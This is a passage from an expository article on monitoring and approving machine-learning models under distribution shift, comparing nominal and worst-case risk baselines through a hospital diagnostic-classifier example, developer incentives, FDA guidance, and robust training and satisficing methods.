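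- The hospital knows both baselines exactly. In practice it would have to use an upper confidence bound, and the worst-case estimate is the less precise of the two. With 1,000 validation patients and a standard error of 1.5 points, the bound on the worst-case risk would be about 18%, and an error rate of 18% would be practically undetectable.
- The fault is present from the first case.

A fault that starts later needs a different kind of monitor. A gambler who placed the best bet against an 18% error rate on each of 5,000 patients, while the true rate was 10%, would lose almost everything. If the rate then rose to 18%, the gambler would need about 22,000 more patients to recover the losses and reach the alarm threshold.

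A change detector avoids this by restarting, as CUSUM does when its score returns to zero. *E-detectors* (2022) gives a general way to build such detectors for sets of distributions, without assuming independent cases. The guarantee is then on the average time to a false alarm, as in the nominal test that restarts at every case. If that average must be at least 10,000 cases, ln(10,000) replaces ln(1/δ), and the delays rise to about 610 cases for the 12% line and about 2,750 for the 15% line.

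### The faults that stay below the line

Some faults never lead to an alarm. Events A and B both have an error rate of 14%, so a monitor with its alarm line at 15% should stay silent. A gambler who uses the best bet against an 18% error rate has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold in either event.

The hospital allowed 5 points above the nominal risk because more complex patients might come. Until they do, errors from any other source can raise the risk by up to 5 points without crossing the alarm line. With complex cases at 20%, the error rate on routine patients can rise from 5% to 11.25% before the overall risk reaches 15%. The fault in event B doubles that rate to 10%, which brings the overall risk to only 14%.

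Whether the monitor detects a fault therefore depends partly on the mix of patients, which is unrelated to the fault. If event B's fault occurs when complex cases make up 20% of patients, the overall risk is 14%, which is too low to trigger an alarm. If complex cases make up 40%, the same fault results in an overall risk of 18%, which the monitor can detect. The hospital is least likely to notice a fault in routine cases when it treats mostly routine patients, which is also when the fault affects the most people.

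The monitor loses information because it tracks only the overall error rate. The plausible set holds the error rate within each group fixed, so event B falls outside it, and a monitor that also tracked patient type could tell event B apart from event A.

The wider the set, the larger the fault that can go undetected. The table below shows this for the sets discussed earlier, assuming the patient mix stays as it was in validation and only the error rate on routine patients changes.

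| Basis of the alarm line | Alarm line | Error on routine patients at which an alarm becomes due | Extra wrong diagnoses accepted per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal risk plus 2 points | 12% | 7.5% | 200 |
| Complex cases up to 40% | 15% | 11.25% | 500 |
| Share of 0.5, inputs and labels jointly | 20% | 17.5% | 1,000 |
| Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.105, jointly | about 26% | about 25% | about 1,600 |
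| Transport radius of 0.2, jointly | 30% | 30% | 2,000 |

With the largest set, the classifier could do as badly on routine patients as on complex ones, and the monitor would still not raise an alarm. A statistician might choose a joint set to be careful about unknown shifts, but using its worst case as the alarm line allows errors at three times the nominal rate.

### The incentive to declare a wide set

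A developer who can choose the plausible set has a reason to choose a wide one. A wider set can raise the alarm line and so make alarms rarer, and an alarm may lead to an investigation, a costly repair or the withdrawal of the product. If the developer declared that complex cases might reach 60% of the mix, for instance, the worst-case risk would be 20%. The hospital would find this hard to dispute, since it can't prove that such a mix will never occur. The declaration might even look responsible, because preparing for harsh conditions is usually a sign of caution.

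Banks also declare a limit on their own bad outcomes. A bank's 99% Value-at-Risk is the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined the six largest commercial banks in Canada. Over 7,354 trading days, they found only two losses above the declared figure, although about 74 would be expected. They estimated that the banks had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

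Pérignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement to several factors, including extreme caution and a failure to allow fully for diversification, which makes a bank's total risk smaller than the sum of its individual risks. The overstatement is not evidence of manipulation. But whatever the motive, losses above the declared figure were so rare that a supervisor who relied on them would have had almost no warning of a moderate increase in risk.

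Banks also have a reason to keep the figure low. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) explains that a bank must hold capital against market risk equal to its declared Value-at-Risk times a multiplier set by regulation. A higher figure therefore ties up more capital. The article examines the opposite temptation, declaring too little risk to save capital. Declaring a high worst-case risk for a classifier carries no similar penalty unless a buyer or regulator imposes one.

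A contract that depends on test results is one way to attach a price. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) studies a principal, such as a regulator, who wants to discourage agents from putting forward ineffective products. The agent pays to take part in a trial and receives a reward that depends on the data. The contract is "incentive-aligned" if an agent can't expect to profit from an ineffective product. As in a fair bet, the reward divided by the cost must have an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in which the product is ineffective.

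For the classifier, the hospital could ask the developer to stake 1 unit on each test patient. The hospital would return 1.059 units for a correct diagnosis and 0.667 for a wrong one. At an error rate of 15%, the developer breaks even on average. At 10% the developer gains about 2% per patient. At 20% the developer loses about 2%, so a developer who knew the error rate was that high would do better to decline the contract.

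*Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) considers contracts in which the reward also depends on what the agent reports. It describes links to scoring rules, payment rules that make an honest report the most profitable one. A similar rule could pay the developer less for a wider declared set.

In these contracts, the principal decides what counts as failure. If the developer could redefine failure as an error rate above 20%, the stakes above would lose their purpose. This suggests that the hospital or a regulator should make the final decision on the plausible set. However, the contracts concern product trials, so applying them to monitoring is an extrapolation.

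A developer has less incentive to declare a high worst-case risk if the hospital uses one declared set for both purchasing and monitoring. Declaring 20% to avoid alarms then also means selling a classifier with a stated risk of 20%. The problem is most serious when the developer can advertise the nominal risk of 10% and choose the set afterwards.

### Whether the alarm in event A is false

The argument for a worst-case line rests largely on event A, in which a nominal monitor raises an alarm about a case mix the hospital had foreseen. The alarm is correct by the nominal test's definition, and the classifier does misdiagnose 40 more patients in every 1,000 than before.

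The classifier makes more errors only because more patients now belong to the group it serves badly, not because it has become worse for anyone.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, argue that a rise in risk is the wrong thing to test. The risk can rise while the deployed model or decision remains the best one available, and it can stay level while a better one exists. They propose to test the gap between the two:

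gap = current risk of the deployed decision − lowest current risk among the alternatives

An alarm is due if the gap exceeds a tolerance. In the paper's example, the old boundary between two police districts is still the best one if demand for the police grows evenly across the city, but a new boundary would work better if demand moves to a different part of the city.

To estimate the gap, Zheng and colleagues split the recent data at random. They find the best alternative on one half and compare it with the deployed decision on the other. Using the same data for both steps would favor the alternative, because it would be fitted to chance features of that data. Their method also infers how the decision-maker weighs competing aims, but a hospital that only counts errors can skip this step. In experiments on synthetic problems, a capacity-allocation task and police zones, the method separated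 harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than tests that did not account for the decision. The guarantees hold only for large samples, and the experiments did not include a diagnostic classifier.

By this standard, whether event A warrants an alarm depends on which other classifiers the hospital could use. If none does better on the new case mix, the gap is zero and no alarm is due. But the rival classifier from the earlier comparison errs on 12% of both groups. It was 2 points worse than the original in validation and is 2 points better in event A, so with a tolerance of 1 point, an alarm would be due. The rival becomes the better classifier when complex cases pass 28% of the mix, well within the 40% limit that the hospital declared acceptable. In event B, repairing the fault would bring the risk back to 10%, so the gap is 4 points.

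The alternatives could also include a second opinion from a doctor. Suppose a doctor's review halves the error rate on complex patients to 15%. Before event A, the hospital would have needed 200 reviews per 1,000 patients to prevent 30 wrong diagnoses. In event A, it would need 360 reviews to prevent 54. Each review prevents as many errors as before, so a hospital that already reviews complex cases has no reason to change its policy, but it will need almost twice as many reviewers. A nominal alarm would alert the hospital to this increase, but a worst-case line at 15% would not.

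## Worst-case figures in decisions to approve or choose a model

A high worst-case figure makes a monitor more lenient, but before deployment it counts against the model. The hospital deploys the classifier only if its worst-case risk is within a set limit. The risk will then stay within that limit as long as the real patients come from a distribution in the plausible set. With a limit of 15%, the diagnostic classifier just qualifies if complex cases can make up at most 40% of patients.

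The guarantee does not cover changes outside the set. For example, if event B's fault coincided with a 40% share of complex cases, the risk would be 18%. An approved classifier therefore still needs monitoring.

The hospital also has to allow for error in the estimate, so it should compare the limit with an upper confidence bound. With 1,000 validation patients, that bound lies about 3 percentage points above the estimate, so a classifier with a true worst-case risk of 14% would fail a 15% limit about nine times in ten. With 10,000 patients, it would still fail a little under half the time.

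### The robustness certificate

Li and colleagues also use the smallest share s at which the worst-case risk stays within the limit to rate the model itself, and call it a certificate of robustness:

s* = inf{s : worst-case risk at share s ≤ limit}

For any share of 0.2 or more, the classifier's worst subpopulation contains all the complex patients and some routine ones. Its worst-case risk is therefore

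(0.2 × 30% + (s − 0.2) × 5%) / s = 5% + 5%/s.

The worst-case risk equals 15% when the subpopulation share s is 0.5, so the certificate is 0.5. Every subpopulation that makes up at least half of the validation population has a risk of at most 15%. A lower certificate is better because it covers smaller groups and larger shifts. A certificate of 0.5 is weak, since the worst 45% of patients have a risk of 16%.

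The table compares the classifier with the rival model that errs on 12% of patients in each group. A certificate of 0 means a model meets the limit on every subpopulation, however small.

| Limit | Classifier's certificate | Highest acceptable share of complex cases | Rival's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.83 | 24% | none, fails at every share |
| 12% | 0.71 | 28% | 0 |
| 15% | 0.50 | 40% | 0 |
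| 20% | 0.33 | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Which model is better by this measure depends on the limit. At 11% the classifier has a certificate and the rival has none, while at 12% the rival's certificate is perfect. A developer who advertises a certificate should state the limit and the attributes that define the subpopulations. If the hospital defined the subpopulations on inputs and labels jointly, the classifier's certificate at 15% would worsen from 0.5 to 0.67.

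Because the worst-case risk falls as the share grows, Li and colleagues can find the certificate by repeatedly halving the range of possible shares. Their search uses the predicted losses without the correction that they apply to the worst-case risk itself, which could make the certificate too favourable. If the loss model predicted 20% for complex patients and 7.5% for routine ones, as in the earlier example, the certificate would be 0.33 instead of 0.5, but the true risk at a share of 0.33 is 20%. A sensible precaution is to calculate the corrected worst-case risk at the share the search returns.

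### Choosing between models of satellite images

Li and colleagues tested whether worst-case figures help to choose a model that will do well on future data. The candidate models sorted satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use, after training on 76,863 images taken up to 2013. The researchers estimated each model's worst-case loss on 11,483 other images from the same period, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

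There were four candidates. Three were image networks that had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

- DenseNet ERM, which minimises the average training loss.
- DenseNet IRM, whose training adds a penalty for features that call for different classifiers in different settings.
- DPN-68, a network with a different architecture.

The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Li and colleagues chose a version that performed about as well as the other three on the validation images, so that average performance would not determine which model to choose.

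The evaluation used cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model heavily for confident mistakes. The subpopulations could differ in image metadata, such as location and cloud cover, and in a second analysis also in the true category.

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
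| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The two criteria led to different choices of model. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the validation images, while CLIP WiSE-FT had a substantially lower worst-case loss than the other three, and its lead grew as the share shrank. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was best by every measure in the table. Its overall loss rose by only 0.06, compared with 0.50 to 0.80 for the others.

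How much the worst-case figure added depends on which measure a buyer would otherwise have used. On average accuracy, CLIP WiSE-FT tied with two other models for first place and DenseNet IRM came last. A buyer who chose DenseNet IRM for its average loss would have done only slightly worse on that measure overall, with a later loss of 2.94 compared with 2.84 for CLIP WiSE-FT. The gap was much larger on African images, where the losses were 4.46 and 3.08.

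The experiment covers one dataset and four models, and its winner was unsurprising because earlier research had already found that CLIP-based models did well on this task. The result is reasonable evidence that worst-case estimates can separate models with similar average performance. But a correct ranking does not show that the later loss will stay below the estimated worst case, which a hospital also needs to know if it treats the estimate as a guarantee.

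### What a refusal costs

A worst-case limit can rule out a useful model because of a shift that never happens. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 12% and rejects the diagnostic classifier because its worst-case risk is 15%. The hospital then keeps using an existing score that errs on 4% of routine patients and 50% of complex ones.

| Share of complex cases | Classifier | Existing score | Difference |
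|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 4% | classifier worse by 1 point |
| 20% (validation) | 10% | 13.2% | classifier better by 3.2 points |
| 40% | 15% | 22.4% | classifier better by 7.4 points |

If the patient mix stays the same, refusing the classifier leads to 320 more wrong diagnoses per 10,000 patients. If the shift that prompted the refusal does occur, the number rises to 740, because the existing score loses more accuracy under the shift than the classifier does.

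The warfarin models from the same study by Li and colleagues show how a limit on worst-case loss could rule out every candidate. The study compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on data from 4,788 patients. The linear model's worst-case loss closely matched the others' for subgroups as small as 5% of patients, which supports choosing the simplest model. But for subgroups of that size, worst-case losses were as much as six times the average loss, so a limit of twice the average would probably have excluded all four.

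Doctors have traditionally found the right warfarin dose by trial and error, and the best dose can differ tenfold between patients. The experiment did not measure how trial and error performs in the same worst 5%, so it does not show whether refusing to approve the model would protect patients.

### Comparing with the alternative

The hospital could address this problem by comparing the classifier with whatever it would use instead, under the same shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple and widely used early warning score. For each subpopulation size, set as a share of all patients, they found the subpopulation on which the model did worst and measured the accuracy of both tools on it. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every size.

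This test is hard on the model in one respect, because the researchers chose patients to expose the model's weaknesses, not qSOFA's. But accuracy is a weak measure for sepsis, because a score that raises many alarms can catch more cases than a model that raises few and still be less accurate. The result would be more persuasive if it included the share of sepsis cases that the model and qSOFA each missed.

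The model's worst subpopulation is also not necessarily the one where the alternative has its greatest advantage. The diagnostic classifier does worst when complex cases are common, but the existing score beats it only when they make up less than 5% of patients. To find the greatest disadvantage, the hospital has to maximise the difference itself:

worst-case excess = max over Q in the plausible set of { risk of the classifier under Q − risk of the alternative under Q }

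The tail-average formula for the worst-case risk also works here if the hospital replaces each patient's loss with the difference between the two models' losses. With s = 0.5, the worst half consists entirely of routine patients, and the excess is 1 point. That is small compared with the advantage of 3.2 points in the current mix and 7.4 points in a mix with fewer routine patients.

The comparison can also reverse the choice between the classifier and its rival. The rival has the lower worst-case risk, 12% against 15%. If complex cases can make up anything from 0% to 40% of patients, the classifier is at most 3 points worse than the rival, while the rival is up to 7 points worse than the classifier. A hospital that wants to limit its worst-case excess would therefore choose the classifier. If complex cases can't fall below 20%, the rival's excess is at most 2 points, and the hospital would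 choose the rival. The choice therefore depends on the lower end of the plausible set, which has no effect on the classifier's worst-case risk.

Neither rule accounts for how likely each mix is. Suppose the share of complex cases is 40% part of the time and 20% the rest. The classifier makes fewer errors in total than its rival unless the heavier mix applies more than 40% of the time. A worst-case limit of 12% selects the rival even if the heavier mix applies only one day a year.

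A fixed limit is equivalent to a comparison with an alternative that has the same risk on every kind of patient. That is realistic if the hospital can buy the rival, and misleading if its only alternative is the existing score. So the reply seems right when the hospital must choose between options it actually has. It has three weaknesses:

- The alternative may be unacceptable too. A 30% error rate on complex patients is better than 50%, but neither may be good enough if the hospital can refer those patients to a specialist.
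- The hospital needs results for the alternative on the same patients. It rarely has them when the alternative is a doctor's judgement, because the doctors would have to assess the validation cases as well.
- The alternative's error rates may change with the patients. Doctors who see more complex cases may become better at them or ask colleagues for help, whereas a fixed score can't.

The first weakness is a good reason to keep a fixed minimum for patients who can be diagnosed safely another way. For other patients, a hospital that rejects a model without measuring the alternative does not know whether it has made them safer.

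### Approval with a warning

A hospital or regulator can also approve a model with a warning label that states the conditions in which it performs badly. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose using worst-case subpopulations to write these labels. The sepsis model's label could warn that the model performs badly in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

However, the researchers found that accuracy fell only slightly when the rate of test orders doubled. They judged the model safe across a wide range of testing practices, although developers might still improve it for hospitals where testing has little connection with sepsis. A single limit on the smallest subpopulation could have ruled out the model because of conditions that few hospitals have.

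For the diagnostic classifier, the warning might be that the error rate exceeds 15% when complex cases make up more than 40% of patients. A buyer can check its own records for that condition before and after purchase. Such a warning is less useful if the worst subpopulation depends on dozens of attributes, because the buyer may have no practical way to tell whether its patients resemble that group.

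### What regulators ask developers to report

The FDA's most relevant guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The draft's validation recommendations mostly concern nominal performance, broken down by group. The FDA wants results for the whole intended population and for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. It warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can hide worse ones in others. It recommends that developers set clinically justified performance goals in advance and report every estimate with a confidence interval. It also recommends that test data generally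 come from sites not used in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

Under these recommendations, the developer of the diagnostic classifier might report error rates of 10% overall, 5% for routine patients and 30% for complex ones. A hospital could then calculate the risk for any mix of the two groups, but not for a vulnerable group that the developer had not listed.

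The group figures may also be imprecise, because the FDA doesn't expect a study to have enough patients for firm conclusions about each subgroup unless the developer makes a specific claim about it. With only 50 complex patients, the 95% confidence interval for their 30% error rate is about 17% to 43%. The risk at a 40% share of complex cases could then be from 10% to 20%.

The draft comes closer to a worst-case assessment with its recommendation that validation should, where appropriate, assess the model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". These changes resemble a plausible set, but the recommendation doesn't specify how large they should be or whether to report the highest risk among them. Under the draft, manufacturers should also identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, which would include a pipeline fault like event B.

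For devices that support a human decision, the FDA also suggests asking whether users do at least as well with the device as they would alone or with another device. In medical imaging, developers typically test this with reader studies, which measure how the same kind of user performs with and without the device. A reader study gives a nominal comparison for the cases it includes. To get a worst-case comparison, the analyst would have to look for the mix of cases in which the device helps least.

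The agency recommends a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance after launch. Changes are measured against an earlier level, so nominal performance is again the natural reference.

The EU AI Act's paragraph on declared accuracy does not specify the data distribution, so a provider of the diagnostic classifier could apparently declare an error rate of either 10% or 15%. Most sellers would presumably prefer 10%. The declared figure is hard to interpret unless the provider also states the patient mix it is based on.

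In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy.

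With such a trade, a regulator would reject fewer useful devices because of unlikely shifts. But the trade relies on monitors that detect faults soon after launch, and setting the alarm threshold at a lenient worst-case figure would make early detection less likely.

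## Whether worst-case baselines make systems degrade gracefully

A worst-case baseline can't by itself make a system degrade gracefully, although graceful degradation is one argument for using it. A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls slowly, instead of collapsing, as the data move away from the validation distribution. The baseline doesn't change any prediction, so when the hospital raises its alarm line from 12% to 15%, the diagnostic classifier gives every patient the same diagnosis as before.

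A worst-case baseline can make a system degrade more gracefully only if people act on it. A developer who must report a worst-case risk may train the model to keep that risk low. A buyer who compares worst-case figures may choose a steadier model. An operator may prepare a fallback, such as an older score or a doctor's review, for conditions where the model is unreliable. People can take these steps without the baseline, so evidence that a step works is only indirect evidence for the baseline.

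### Training for the worst case

Robust training is the most direct route, since it makes the worst-case risk the quantity that the developer minimises. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, tested it in a simple game for four software agents. Each agent chooses a safe or a risky action. When more agents take the risk, the possible reward rises, but so does the chance that the whole team falls into a trap:

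probability of the trap = (0.6 + shift) × share of agents that take the risk

If all four agents take the risk, the team has a 60% chance of falling into the trap without a shift and always falls into it at a shift of 0.4. A team whose agents all play safe never falls into it, whatever the shift.

The agents learn in the unshifted game, but robust training makes them more cautious about choices with uncertain outcomes. It values what follows a choice at

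average value − radius × (highest possible value − lowest possible value).

If a risky choice is worth 0.4 on average and its outcomes range from 0 to 1, the agent values it at only 0.1 with a radius of 0.3. A safe choice with a narrow range of outcomes loses much less value. With a radius of 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

Ghosh and colleagues trained teams with different radii and then tested them without further learning. The table shows their average return (higher is better).

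| Training radius | Return without a shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

Ordinary training lost 90% of its return under the shift, whereas robust training with a radius of 0.3 lost 22%. In the unshifted game, robust training's return was 5% to 9% lower than ordinary training's. Most of the benefit came from the first small increase in the radius, and increases beyond 0.2 made no meaningful difference.

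Whether better performance under shift justifies worse performance without it depends on how often the shift occurs. If the game alternated between no shift and a shift of 0.4, training with a radius of 0.3 would earn more than ordinary training once the shift applied more than about 12% of the time.

These figures come from only three training runs per setting. For ordinary training without a shift, the average is 0.366 and the spread is 0.444, so robust training's apparent disadvantage there could be due to chance. The gain from robust training under the shift is much larger relative to its spread. But the game favours robust training because it includes an option that no shift can harm, and few real tasks have one. A classifier that must diagnose complex patients, for example, has no safe action to choose.

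Robust methods trained with the same radius can also degrade quite differently. Ghosh and colleagues compared their method, which uses neural networks, with an earlier robust method that keeps a separate estimate for every situation, using a radius of 0.3 for both. As the shift grew from 0 to 0.5, the earlier method's return fell by more than half, from about 0.367 to 0.156, while the new method's return declined much less. Reporting only the training radius therefore does not show how gracefully a system will degrade.

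Robust training may also need more data, because the learner has to infer the worst case from experience under normal conditions. The theoretical limit on the new method's losses includes a separate term for errors in this inference. The method also excludes shifts that would produce outcomes never seen in normal play, since the agents can't learn about those outcomes.

### The shape and size of the training set of shifts

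The benefit of robust training depends on which shifts the developer trains against. Earlier robust methods for logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of classifier, assumed that every input was equally likely to change. With the weights from *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, inputs can differ in this respect. For an input with two categories, the weight, or cost of changing it, is

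ln(chance that the input stays the same / chance that it changes).

Suppose a patient's recorded sex has a 90% chance of staying the same and a self-reported symptom has a 60% chance, perhaps because the hospital often rewords its questionnaire. Their weights are 2.2 and 0.41. With a total budget of 0.105, a worst-case shift can change the sex of about 5% of patients or the symptom of about 26%. The developer thus gives up less of the model's accuracy to protect against unlikely changes.

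Compared with the best existing method, the weighted version reduced average calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) by up to 36% and worst-case calibration error by up to 42%. It also raised average AUROC by up to 18% and worst-case AUROC by up to 48%. These are the largest improvements across many datasets, so typical ones were smaller, but they are good evidence that a better description of the likely shifts can improve average and worst-case performance together.

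If the uncertainty set is too large, worst-case training can produce a worse system than ordinary training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* illustrates this with ten shops that order stock before they know the demand. If a shop runs short, it can bring in stock from another shop or place an emergency order at 30 per unit. The training data come from a period of lower demand, so ordinary training leads the shops to order too little.

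Robust methods generally reduced total cost when the assumed rise in demand was smaller than the real one. When the assumed rise was larger, the result depended on the price of early orders. At 5 per unit, worst-case training overstocked the shops and led to a substantially higher total cost than ordinary training. It did avoid emergency orders, so a manager who looked only at those would have judged it a success. At 20 per unit, excess stock was expensive enough to limit the overstocking.

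A developer who retrained the diagnostic classifier robustly would hope to get roughly the rival classifier, which errs on 12% of both routine and complex patients. Its nominal risk is 2 points higher than the diagnostic classifier's, but its risk is 3 points lower when complex cases reach 40%. Such a model may not exist. If complex patients are hard to diagnose because the hospital doesn't record the relevant symptoms, robust training can raise the error rate on routine patients without lowering it much on complex ones.

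### Choosing a steadier model

A buyer can benefit from robustness without retraining by choosing a model that already has it. This seems to have worked for the satellite images, where the worst-case loss pointed to the CLIP-based model. But the choice improves real performance only if the candidates differ under shifts that actually occur.

The sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues was less encouraging. They compared a classical model with a robust one over a range of subpopulation shares and found that performance differed significantly only at shares of 0.1 or less. A move between the study's two hospitals corresponded to a share of 0.39, where the comparison gave a buyer no clear reason to prefer either model.

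A share of 0.1 allows a test order to become up to ten times as common. At the first hospital, where doctors tested 11% of patients, that would mean testing almost everyone. A hospital might do this during an epidemic, so the difference between the models is a reason to choose the robust one if both are equally good in ordinary use. It is only a weak reason to accept a noticeably higher nominal risk.

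A likely reason the models looked alike at larger shares is that moderate changes in testing did little harm to either one. Sampling error probably isn't the reason, because worst-case estimates are more precise at those shares. If a model already degrades gracefully over the plausible range, neither a worst-case baseline nor a robust replacement can help much.

### A slope instead of a boundary

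A worst-case guarantee stops at the edge of the plausible set. Robust satisficing replaces this boundary with a slope. The developer sets a target for the risk, and the risk may exceed the target only in proportion to the distance of the shift:

risk under Q ≤ target + k × distance between Q and the validation distribution

This has to hold for every distribution Q. The developer looks for the model with the smallest k, called its fragility. No value of k works if the target is lower than the model's nominal risk. Of all the methods here, this one comes closest to formally defining graceful degradation, because k limits how quickly performance can fall.

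The hospital could use it to compare the diagnostic classifier with the rival and with the existing score, which is wrong for 4% of routine patients and 50% of complex ones. If distance is the change in the share of complex cases, the fragilities are as follows.

| Model | Nominal risk | Fragility with a 12% target | Fragility with a 15% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | 10% | 22.5 | 18.75 |
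| Rival | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Existing score | 13.2% | misses the target | 43.75 |

With a target of 12%, the classifier's risk is at most 12% + 22.5% × 0.2 = 16.5% when complex cases reach 40%. This guarantee is looser than the exact worst-case risk of 15%, but it also holds if the hospital's forecast was wrong. At 60% complex cases, which is outside the plausible set, the risk is at most 21%.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* compares the two approaches through upper limits on the loss that a model adds under a shift. Leaving out sampling error and a term that all methods share, the limits are:

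- Ordinary training: L × distance of the shift.
- Worst-case optimisation: L × the part of the distance that lies outside the plausible set, plus a cost that grows with the size of the set.
- Robust satisficing: k × distance of the shift, plus the margin between the target and the lowest achievable training loss.

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data shift, and k is never larger than L. Worst-case optimisation therefore shortens the distance over which harm builds up, while satisficing reduces the harm per unit of distance. Both add some loss that remains even if no shift occurs.

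An upper limit can fall without any change in the model, as a small example in the same paper shows. A developer chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in the training data. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which gives a loss of 0. If z may move by an average distance of up to r, the worst-case loss is

(1 − x) + r·x = 1 − x(1 − r).

For any r below 1, this is smallest at x = 1, so worst-case optimisation chooses the same value as ordinary training. If z then moves to 3, both methods have a loss of 2.

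Satisficing with a target of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 without a shift and 0.2 when z is 3. It does worse than ordinary training when z is between 0 and about 1.4 and better outside that range. In this example, only satisficing changes how the system degrades, and it does so by allowing a considerable loss in normal conditions.

According to the paper's theory, worst-case optimisation is preferable when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the developer can use that size as the radius. Satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. Neither ranking holds for every problem, because the theory compares upper limits on losses, not actual losses.

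Simulations of a retailer that stocks two products mostly agreed. A shortage of the second product cost more than a shortage of the first. The researchers tried 500 random directions of shift for the case where only the size of the shift is known. Overall, worst-case optimisation had lower losses than satisficing, and satisficing did worse than ordinary training. Satisficing fell further behind ordinary training as the shift grew, which is the opposite of what a developer would want from a robust method.

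When the direction of the shift was known, the outcome depended on which product became more popular. Both methods tend to hold more of the second product as a precaution. If demand for that product rose much more than the developer had estimated, both methods could improve on ordinary training, and satisficing could do best. If demand rose mainly for the first product, the extra stock was of the wrong product, and satisficing quickly got worse as the assumed size of the shift increased. Satisficing might suit a hospital that expects more complex cases, because it knows the direction of the shift, but an unexpected pipeline fault may not follow that direction.

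### Satisficing with language models

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) applies satisficing to eight language models whose predictions are combined with adjustable weights. The procedure repeatedly finds the mix of classes on which the loss most exceeds the target, relative to that mix's Kullback-Leibler distance from the normal mix, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it, leaving the models unchanged.

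Two of the four tests used deliberately severe shifts, in which every test case belonged to the class that was hardest for the models. One task was to rate film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5), and the other was to sort questions into six types (TREC). The remaining two tests used natural shifts. In CivilComments, the models identified toxic comments, and the table gives the lowest accuracy for any demographic group. In HuffPost, the researchers fitted the weights on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on later years, and the table gives the result for the worst year.

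| Way of setting the weights | SST-5, hardest class | TREC, hardest class | CivilComments, worst group | HuffPost, worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 28.3% | 67.1% | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 32.5% | 69.9% | 57.7% | 75.6% |
| Earlier satisficing method | 28.8% | 66.9% | 56.3% | 76.7% |
| New satisficing method | 36.3% | 72.0% | 59.7% | 77.2% |

The new method had the highest accuracy in all four tests. Worst-case weighting beat average-loss weighting in three of them, but on HuffPost it reduced accuracy in the worst year by 1.2 points and overall accuracy from 78.1% to 76.3%. Protecting against a change in the mix of classes apparently didn't help with how news changed over time.

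The earlier satisficing method did about as well as average-loss weighting, or slightly worse, so the satisficing objective can't fully explain the new method's success. The new method also differs in how it measures loss, using the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and in how it solves the problem, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

On the film reviews, Cetinkaya and colleagues varied the target from 0.65 to 0.94 on the squared-error scale. A higher target raised accuracy under the severe shift, with a peak near 0.9, but lowered accuracy when there was no shift. With a target below about 0.75, the method no longer beat worst-case weighting. A developer who doesn't know how severe the shift will be has no obvious way to choose a target from this range, and choosing the radius in worst-case optimisation poses much the same problem.

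At best, the ensemble correctly classified 36.3% of the hardest class of film reviews. This is 8 points better than average-loss weighting, but few users would call it graceful degradation. Reweighting existing models can help only to the extent that some of them are good at the cases that become common.

### Falling back on a cautious prediction

A system can also degrade gracefully by relying less on its model when the inputs look unfamiliar. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, add this behaviour to a finished model without retraining it. Their method mixes the model's prediction with a fallback that the user chooses in advance:

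prediction = T × model's prediction + (1 − T) × fallback

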